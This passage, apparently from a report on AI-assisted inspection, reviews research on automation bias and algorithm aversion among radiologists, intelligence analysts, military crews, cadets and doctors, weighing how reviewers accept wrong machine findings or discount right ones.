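| 70% | 1/4 | 37% | 60% |

Underweighting can change decisions as well as probability estimates. A radiologist who recommends follow-up whenever the probability exceeds 40% should recommend it in the first two rows, but would not do so with the measured weights. If the patient has the condition, the radiologist has in effect rejected a correct finding.

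The weights come from the 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. For 33 of them, at least two weeks passed between readings of the same patient, which made them less likely to defend their first answer. The other 35 read 50 X-rays without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

The size of the underweighting is less certain than its direction. In two other models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the AI's weights were 0.25 and 0.53, while the radiologist's own reading had a weight of about 1. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. The analysis describes the average radiologist, and individual weights varied.

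### Why underweighting does not explain the lack of benefit

A person who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone whose only mistake is automation neglect makes better decisions with the AI than without it. Underweighting alone would have left the radiologists better off, so something else must have cancelled the gain.

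They found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the AI's prediction is 30%. A radiologist who treats that prediction as new evidence will go above 50%, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's figure probably reflects the same shadow, so the radiologist would be counting the shadow twice. If anything, the AI's lower figure is a reason to go below 50%.

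The radiologists' estimates showed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although correct reasoning would have led to lower ones. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

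The experiment is therefore strong evidence that experts can discount a good machine, but it does not support simply telling them to trust it more. Giving the AI more weight (a higher b) would bring radiologists closer to the correct estimate where the AI is confident. Where it is uncertain, they would move further in the wrong direction unless they also learned to allow for the fact that they and the AI are reading the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists use the AI, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI.

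Open distrust probably wasn't the main reason the radiologists underweighted the AI's findings. They had seen 50 examples of its output and a summary of its performance, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. People's opinions were also a poor guide to their behaviour in Skitka's experiment, where students underrated their aid but followed it too much.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. The cases were real but old, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. This may have made the radiologists less careful, but a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists in the study also did about as well as those who had originally diagnosed the patients.

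The results also seem to conflict with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, but the machine's output differed between the two experiments. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a single category for each image, which they could adopt as it was. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw a probability and had to decide how far to move towards it. An average weight of 0.26 also doesn't mean that a radiologist rejects three-quarters of the AI's findings. A small shift can change a decision when the radiologist is close to the threshold, and the change will be for the worse if the AI is wrong.

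### What intelligence analysts say about trusting AI

Intelligence analysts, like inspectors, often have to judge a conclusion without quickly learning whether it was right. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) studied 30 incidents in which intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. The incidents came from 29 people, including analysts and collectors, whose careers spanned many parts of the US military and intelligence agencies. The most prominent factors in their trust were how well the AI performed and whether they could understand its output.

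An early report on the research, CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, describes the research setting as naval intelligence and lists other factors that might affect trust, including the fear of losing one's job to AI. An analyst with that fear has a motive to discount even accurate findings.

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the same incidents to see how other people had affected trust in the AI. Of the 27 instances, 17 concerned how people had built the system. In ten of these, participants cared whether users or subject experts had helped develop it. The other seven concerned the people who had supplied or labelled its data.

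Much of this distrust looks like good judgement. One participant had lost trust in a system because the analysts who labelled its training data could never answer "I don't know", which was a good reason to doubt its results. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes another of Dorton and Harper's examples. A predictive tool did well in tests when it had enough data, but real operations could never supply enough. Users lost trust in the tool, and they were right not to rely on it.

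Analysts seem to want the kind of evidence that would have helped in both cases. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government booklet, lists "How do I know whether this AI is any good?" among the questions people asked its writers. An analyst who has no answer may sensibly discount a correct finding, as the Israeli soldiers may have done when they had few details.

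In at least one of the incidents, people did doubt a correct finding. Analysts at another organisation told a participant that an AI's output could not have been accurate, but it was. Other incidents, however, involve automation bias. Two participants lost trust in an AI because colleagues had come to depend on it and could no longer recognise its errors. In another incident, an AI produced an estimate long before human analysts finished their own work, which took a month or more. By the time the analysts found that the AI's figure was off, people had already "latched on to" it and passed it to their bosses.

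These accounts show that discounting and over-reliance can exist in the same organisation, and that seeing colleagues rely too much on an AI can make someone distrust it. They don't show how common either problem is, because participants chose which incident to describe, and people are more likely to remember a dramatic failure than a correct finding they ignored. The interviews also concern trust, which is a poor guide to what people do with a particular finding. Dorton acknowledges that some of the incidents may reflect users noticing that a system performs badly rather than anything about trust.

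Hood (2023), of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, studied behaviour as well as attitudes for *The Devil You Don't Know*, running two sets of controlled experiments during a fellowship at the National Intelligence University. Participants who called themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, which Hood interprets as an apparent aversion to the AI.

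Their reluctance did not necessarily make them less accurate. Experienced professionals performed better when the AI's recommendations were easier to interpret. They said they had relied more on these recommendations, but their decisions showed no increase in reliance. They also performed better and disliked the AI less when they could choose how much explanation to receive, regardless of the level they chose. Participants who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when the format changed each time.

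Hood's experiments give some support to the idea that people who see themselves as experts resist machine advice. However, "experienced professionals" is a broader group than working intelligence analysts, and the participants judged their own expertise. People who dislike an AI may also still accept its correct findings.

The direct evidence on analysts consists of a few dozen incidents recalled in interviews and Hood's controlled experiments with a broader group. Neither shows how often analysts reject correct findings in their real work. The claim that analysts discount machine findings too much rests mostly on studies of people in other jobs.

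### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military disasters seem to illustrate opposite errors. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the usual example of people trusting a machine too much. In one, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

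The other case involves the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and missiles. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew acted on the belief that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's recordings later showed that Aegis had correctly registered it as climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code.

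The Vincennes crew misread or overlooked correct data, much like the pilots who failed to notice conflicts between their instruments. There is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis, so the incident is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. It gave the crew separate pieces of information that they had to put together, and its large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A crew member also reported a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left.

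Single cases can show that trained people make an error in real operations, which an experiment with students or a survey about imaginary strikes cannot do. They can also reveal causes that researchers had not thought to test, such as a display that hides the direction of a change. But they provide almost no evidence of how often the error occurs. Investigators study these crews because people died. A crew that ignores a false alarm and holds its fire may leave only a line in a log, and so may a crew that wrongly dismisses a real threat that then turns away. Without those cases, nobody can calculate a or r. There is also no unaided baseline, because nobody can know what the same crews would have done without the machine.

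The two disasters may have the same cause. Both crews believed they were under threat, had little time and fired. A readiness to see an attack and respond to it would explain both decisions without assuming that either crew generally trusted or distrusted machines. The Patriot system's output happened to match its crew's belief, while the Vincennes's system held data that contradicted its crew's.

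## The case that machine-assisted review is better overall

Reviewers can accept many of a machine's errors and still do better with it than without it, as Skitka's students did. The best evidence that experts can do the same is a breast-screening trial that followed patients for two years.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, because a single reader misses more cancers. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how AI-supported reading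 worked:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image before turning on the AI's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests, except for obvious false alarms.

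The scores were good at picking out the cancers. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the roughly 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening. The radiologists did not simply defer to the AI. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk category, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. The table also includes the number of readings from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) and cancer counts from the ecancer press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

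| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group therefore had more cancers found at screening and no significant increase in false alarms, with 44% fewer readings.

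### What interval cancers measure

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. A screening programme only investigates the women it recalls, so if the AI and the radiologist both overlook a tumour, nobody knows at the time, but the tumour may grow until the woman notices a lump. Counting interval cancers therefore gives a delayed and imperfect measure of missed tumours. Some are new or fast-growing tumours that no reader could have seen, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

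Interval cancers are also worth measuring because a higher detection rate can be misleading. A programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, without preventing any later diagnoses.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable in exchange for the reduced workload, so the trial met its main goal. It showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

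The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs similar care, because the two percentages have different denominators. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from chance, the likely reason is that AI-supported reading found some cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), screening would still have found 78.4% of its cancers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra detections, and its value depends on whether those cancers were dangerous. Many probably were, since Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer.

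The trial does not show that the radiologists were free of automation bias. Lång and colleagues designed it "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a high score to make radiologists more suspicious and a low score to make them less likely to recall a healthy woman. They saw no sign of harmful bias, since the false-alarm rate had not changed. But that rate is weak evidence about omission errors, and some of the 82 interval cancers may have been visible tumours that a radiologist dismissed partly because of a low score. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe.

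### Earlier software that brought no gain

Older software, known as computer-aided detection, also marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Large studies of everyday practice then found little or no benefit.

One of these studies covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. According to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, radiologists using the software recalled 32% more women and sent 20% more for biopsies, with no clear improvement in early detection. They had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer the software marked.

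Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 later mammograms. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, with almost identical false-alarm rates. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways detected a significantly smaller share of cancers with the software (83.3% against 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult cases. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible lesions if the software had not marked them, which is consistent with omission errors.

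The software has changed a lot since then. The Swedish system used deep learning, and its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Screening found cancer in more than a quarter of the women in its highest-risk category, so its strongest warnings deserved attention that the old marks did not. The Swedish programme also used the AI to decide where a second reader was most useful, while the American radiologists had to sort through the marks themselves.

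The studies also used different baselines. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the US studies compared one reader using software with one reader without it, while the Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading with two readers. Even the older software did reasonably well against two readers. In an English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than two readers did, with no significant rise in false alarms. That result does not show how much the AI would help a radiologist who already works alone.

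### Better than people alone, but often worse than the machine

The Swedish trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks in medicine and many other fields.

Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, allows results from such different tasks to be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

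The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

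Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers will become less useful as machines become better than them at the task, unless they have information the machine lacks or can do a different part of the work.

The same researchers published an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. The negative figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so the 0.53 may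 be too high. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

These averages support only part of the case for assisted review. They show that people usually do better with AI than without it, but not that a human reviewer usually improves on the AI's results.

### Why trials and planted-error experiments seem to disagree

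Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists did badly on mammograms with wrong suggestions, while the Swedish trial found a benefit overall. Both results can be true of the same radiologists, because the overall effect depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let G be the number of percentage points by which right findings raise accuracy above the unaided baseline, and L the number by which wrong findings lower it. With a machine error rate of e,

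change in accuracy = (1 − e) × G − e × L

The change is positive when e is less than G / (G + L). Suppose, as before, that the very experienced radiologists would have rated 75% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions. Then G is 7.3 and L is 29.5, so the machine helps if it is wrong less than about 20% of the time. In the main part of the experiment it was wrong 30% of the time, which would lower their accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. If it were wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 5.5 points, even if they were just as easily misled.

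A low overall error rate can mislead when the problem is rare. Software that cleared every woman in the Swedish trial would have been wrong in fewer than 1% of cases but would have missed every cancer. For missed cancers, e has to be the AI's error rate among women who have cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. The AI therefore erred much more often on the cancers that radiologists also tended to miss.

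Trials and planted-error experiments also make different comparisons. A trial compares review with and without the machine, so the benefits of correct findings can offset the harm from wrong ones. A planted-error experiment measures that harm separately. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) measured both the benefits and the harm. Three radiologists, working in pairs, assessed 758 old mammograms without AI and then again with it at least six weeks later. The AI was a commercial product whose errors were not planted, and half the women had cancer.

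| | Missed cancers, out of 379 | False alarms, out of 379 healthy women | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 53 | 148 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 | 133 |

With the AI, the radiologists made 48 fewer errors in total but missed 23 more cancers. They found 16 cancers that they had missed before and missed 39 that they had found before. Whether this looks like a success or serious automation bias depends on whether one looks only at total errors or only at the 39 newly missed cancers. As in the meta-analysis, the radiologists did better with the AI than alone, but the AI by itself made the fewest errors.

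The extra misses probably occurred because the AI's threshold came from an earlier study, which had matched it to radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Cancer was common in this list, so the radiologists had become quick to suspect it, and the AI's many negative results made them more cautious about flagging it. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere because the study had only three radiologists, who always used the AI second.

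Finally, nobody in a screening trial is trying to fool the AI. Tumours do not adapt to the software, so the error rate in a trial is a reasonable guide to later error rates, provided the patients and equipment stay similar. An opponent who knows the machine's weaknesses can look for cases that it will get wrong. Among those cases e could be close to 100%, however reliable the machine is elsewhere, and the benefit reviewers get from correct findings would almost disappear from the formula. Planted-error experiments are then the better guide, because they measure what reviewers do when the machine is wrong. Their results may still be too optimistic if the opponent can also choose errors that reviewers find convincing.

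### When one missed case matters greatly

Whether a lower total error rate is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI prevented 71 false alarms but led to 23 additional missed cancers. In that set of cases, using it was worthwhile only if a missed cancer was less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would surely consider a missed cancer much worse than that. Ordinary screening involves far more healthy women, so preventing false alarms would matter more, but the radiologists would also behave differently.

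An average gain also does not show which cases get worse. A screening programme can reasonably accept a new method that misses a few cancers the old one would have found, if it finds many more that the old one would have missed. An arms-control body cannot treat breaches as interchangeable in this way, because catching ten minor reporting errors does not make up for missing one dangerous model that a state has concealed.

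The Swedish researchers could also eventually count the cancers they missed, because untreated tumours tend to cause symptoms and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. A state that has hidden a breach has reason to keep it hidden. Without an equivalent of these later diagnoses, an inspectorate could record fewer disputes and faster reviews for years without learning that its inspectors were missing the most important cases.

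## Whether expertise and training protect reviewers

An inspectorate that rarely learns which breaches it missed cannot count on its inspectors to learn from their mistakes. It has to choose or train people who will catch a machine's errors from the start, and the three views disagree about whether that is possible. Hiring experts solves little if they accept wrong findings much as novices do, and it could make things worse if they mainly discount right ones. The results so far conflict. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions on mammograms better than their juniors, but experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones.

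### Nuclear experts looking for cooling towers

International nuclear safeguards are checks on whether states use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Much of the work is examining images, and researchers are developing software to help. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, on what happens when such software is wrong.

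In one experiment, people looked at photographs and decided whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete kind with a narrow waist that stands beside many nuclear power stations. Smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam served as distractions. Some participants had a simulated aid that drew a box around anything it identified as a cooling tower and was right 80% of the time. The novices came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experts were a few of Sandia's own specialists in the nuclear fuel cycle.

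When the aid was right, both novices and experts did better than without it. When it was wrong, novices did worse than unaided novices, but experts did no worse than without it. The mammography experiment had no such unaided baseline.

That is the best result an inspectorate could hope for, but it comes from what Gastelum and colleagues call a small case study. With so few experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate harm. The task was also easy for them, since a fuel-cycle specialist can tell at a glance whether the tower inside a box is a cooling tower. Novices were often unsure and deferred to the box. In the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues add that on the most difficult images, novices relied on the aid more than experts did. They also note that the experts' results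 had similar implications to those from a letter-search task, which needs no special knowledge.

So the experts may have been protected simply because they could answer the question themselves. Gastelum and colleagues warn that this protection could fail in practice. They assume that even new safeguards inspectors are experts in their field, but expect that inspectors will sometimes have to assess unfamiliar technology or equipment, and may then decide more like novices. A cooling tower is a clear, well-defined target, but another paper from the laboratory, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022), recommends testing an aid on the actual task, especially when people are looking for something vague or ill-defined.

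Evidence from medicine also suggests that training in the subject helps. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* estimated that the more senior residents' odds of error were about one-eleventh those of the junior residents (odds ratio 0.09). But an effect this large in a sample of 20 is probably an overestimate, and the residents read written descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves.

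Seeing the machine's answer first can weaken the protection that expertise gives. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. However, when physicians saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement, and so had no answer of their own to compare with it, they too became more likely to defer to it.

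### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied a much larger group with some professional training. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only civilians who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomized whether the recommendation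 was right.

The table gives the results for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

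Like the 7% for the pathologists, the figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, so they understate the influence of wrong advice. The regression, which uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, gives estimates about twice as high. In both analyses, cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as civilians.

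Even these estimates do not exactly measure the *a* of the earlier formula. Participants whose first answer was already wrong had no reason to switch when the AI gave the same wrong answer, so these cases count as resisting the advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, little better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11% of cadets' right answers and 35% of civilians'. The true rates are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the gap between the groups may be wider than in the published figures.

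The figures of about 45% for "algorithm aversion" are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The design would have produced about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice for the civilians and 524 for the cadets, and the published totals are close to these, at 1,592 and 516. But only about half of those trials should have involved a contradiction. The trials with "rejected" right advice therefore probably include many in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

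A simple calculation supports this reading. If the AI was right in half of the trials, 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with correct advice, and people are unlikely to have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, rather than because they distrusted the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that cadets or civilians discount correct findings, and the similar percentages do not show that the two groups are equally averse to AI.

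Rejecting the advice was also reasonable in this experiment, because there were only two possible answers and the source was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Participants did not know this. They were told only whether the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while civilians switched about as often under either description. Paying attention to a tool's testing record is a good habit, but it could not help here because the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

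### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so participants were not randomly assigned to be cadets or civilians. 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but a participant's readiness to change it could well depend on what they think of AI.

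The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but neither AI background nor practice score significantly predicted errors in the regression. This counts against the simplest explanation, that knowledge of AI protected them, though 870 trials may be too few to detect a modest effect. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the civilians and less likely to find it sinister, but they were more worried about its dangers and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

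Cadets may also have been less willing to change their minds in general. They switched about half as often as the civilians overall, including in response to human analysts. Part of the gap could therefore come from a stricter threshold for switching (criterion, in signal detection theory) rather than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity). Separating the two would require their switching rates for right and wrong advice on trials where the advice contradicted them.

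### How reliance changes with knowledge of AI

The civilians were a small part of the sample from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining familiarity (what the person had heard or read), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications).

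Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to overestimate it, and people with a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice did rise and then fall, from 20% at the lowest level of background to 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

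The rise in switching is better supported than the fall. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Based on the published coefficients, the fitted curve peaks at a background score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure matches the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores in the sample, just under 0.9, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. In the raw averages, switching peaks at a lower score, near the typical participant's, so the downturn may be real, but its size is uncertain.

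Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so a change in the switching rate doesn't show whether people made fewer errors. A person who switches 16% of the time could be well calibrated or merely stubborn. Their results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are more useful. When these people switched between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests better judgement about when to follow the AI, though people with more AI background may differ in other ways.

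Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The skilled participants were also more sensitive to the AI's testing record, switching about 20% of the time when it had supposedly been tested extensively and 16% when it had not. The least skilled switched at similar rates in both cases, perhaps because people who cannot do the task accept help regardless of its source. The cadets' similar sensitivity to testing may therefore come partly from being better at identifying aircraft.

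### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Researchers in Pakistan tested doctors who had also been trained to use large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the course had to include hands-on practice.

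Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors planted in three of six |
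|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six patients, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the three patients with sound recommendations, they averaged about 62% on the other three on both measures. The planted errors would then have lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points and the first-choice score by about 29. The effect was presumably larger on doctors who read the recommendations.

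The trial shows that knowing about automation bias, having a medical degree and being free to ignore the machine are not enough to prevent large losses. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse.

Like the mammography experiment, the trial has no unaided baseline. A second trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, provides a rough one. Its 58 doctors, who had similar training, averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If the patients in the two trials were equally hard to diagnose, doctors who received flawed recommendations still did better than doctors who received none.

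The scoring may help explain this result. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the registration of the planted-error trial, explains that doctors earned points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for choosing sensible next steps, so a recommendation with a serious error could still have been useful in other ways. But the trials are only loosely comparable, and the doctors in the first trial may simply have had easier cases.

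The second trial also found that the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it. Doctors with this kind of training therefore lost accuracy when the model was wrong and didn't get its full benefit when they could use it, which fits the first two views. The results also fit the third view, since doctors who could use the model scored far higher than colleagues who couldn't.

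### Three kinds of expertise

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate three kinds of expertise: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the tool, and practice at catching the tool's errors.

A reviewer who knows the subject can reach an answer independently and so notice that the machine's answer is wrong. Such knowledge seems to have been enough for the Sandia specialists, because they could check an answer at a glance. The doctors in Pakistan also knew their subject, but checking a diagnosis means reconstructing an argument from many findings, and a plausible wrong answer can influence how someone reads them. The pilots' omission errors suggest that subject knowledge doesn't make people look in the first place. It can also make people too resistant to a machine's advice. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a paper in *Organization Science*, suggests that the most experienced workers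 were best able to complement an algorithmic tool but rejected its advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences.

Someone who knows the tool can predict where it will fail. General knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured, is a weak substitute. The intelligence worker who distrusted a system because its labellers could never answer "I don't know" could tell which of its results to doubt. A doctor who takes a course on language models learns that they sometimes make convincing mistakes, but has no particular reason to doubt one patient's recommendation more than another's.

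Reviewers can practise by looking for real or planted errors in a tool's output and then learning which ones they missed. There is some evidence that this works. Among the students who supervised a simulated space capsule, those who had already seen their aid fail were less likely to accept its later wrong diagnosis. But the numbers were small, and the lesson may not have lasted beyond the experiment. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, then rated how much it had influenced them. This exercise could provide such practice, because comparing the two rankings with the right answer would show each student when the chatbot had misled them.

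Such practice could also cause algorithm aversion, since trainees who see mostly planted errors may learn to reject everything. An exercise would need to include plenty of correct findings, with errors at roughly the tool's real rate, and count the correct findings that trainees reject as well as the errors they miss. But if the tool is good, a trainee might see only one or two errors in a hundred findings.

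## How tool reliability, rare errors and workload affect scrutiny

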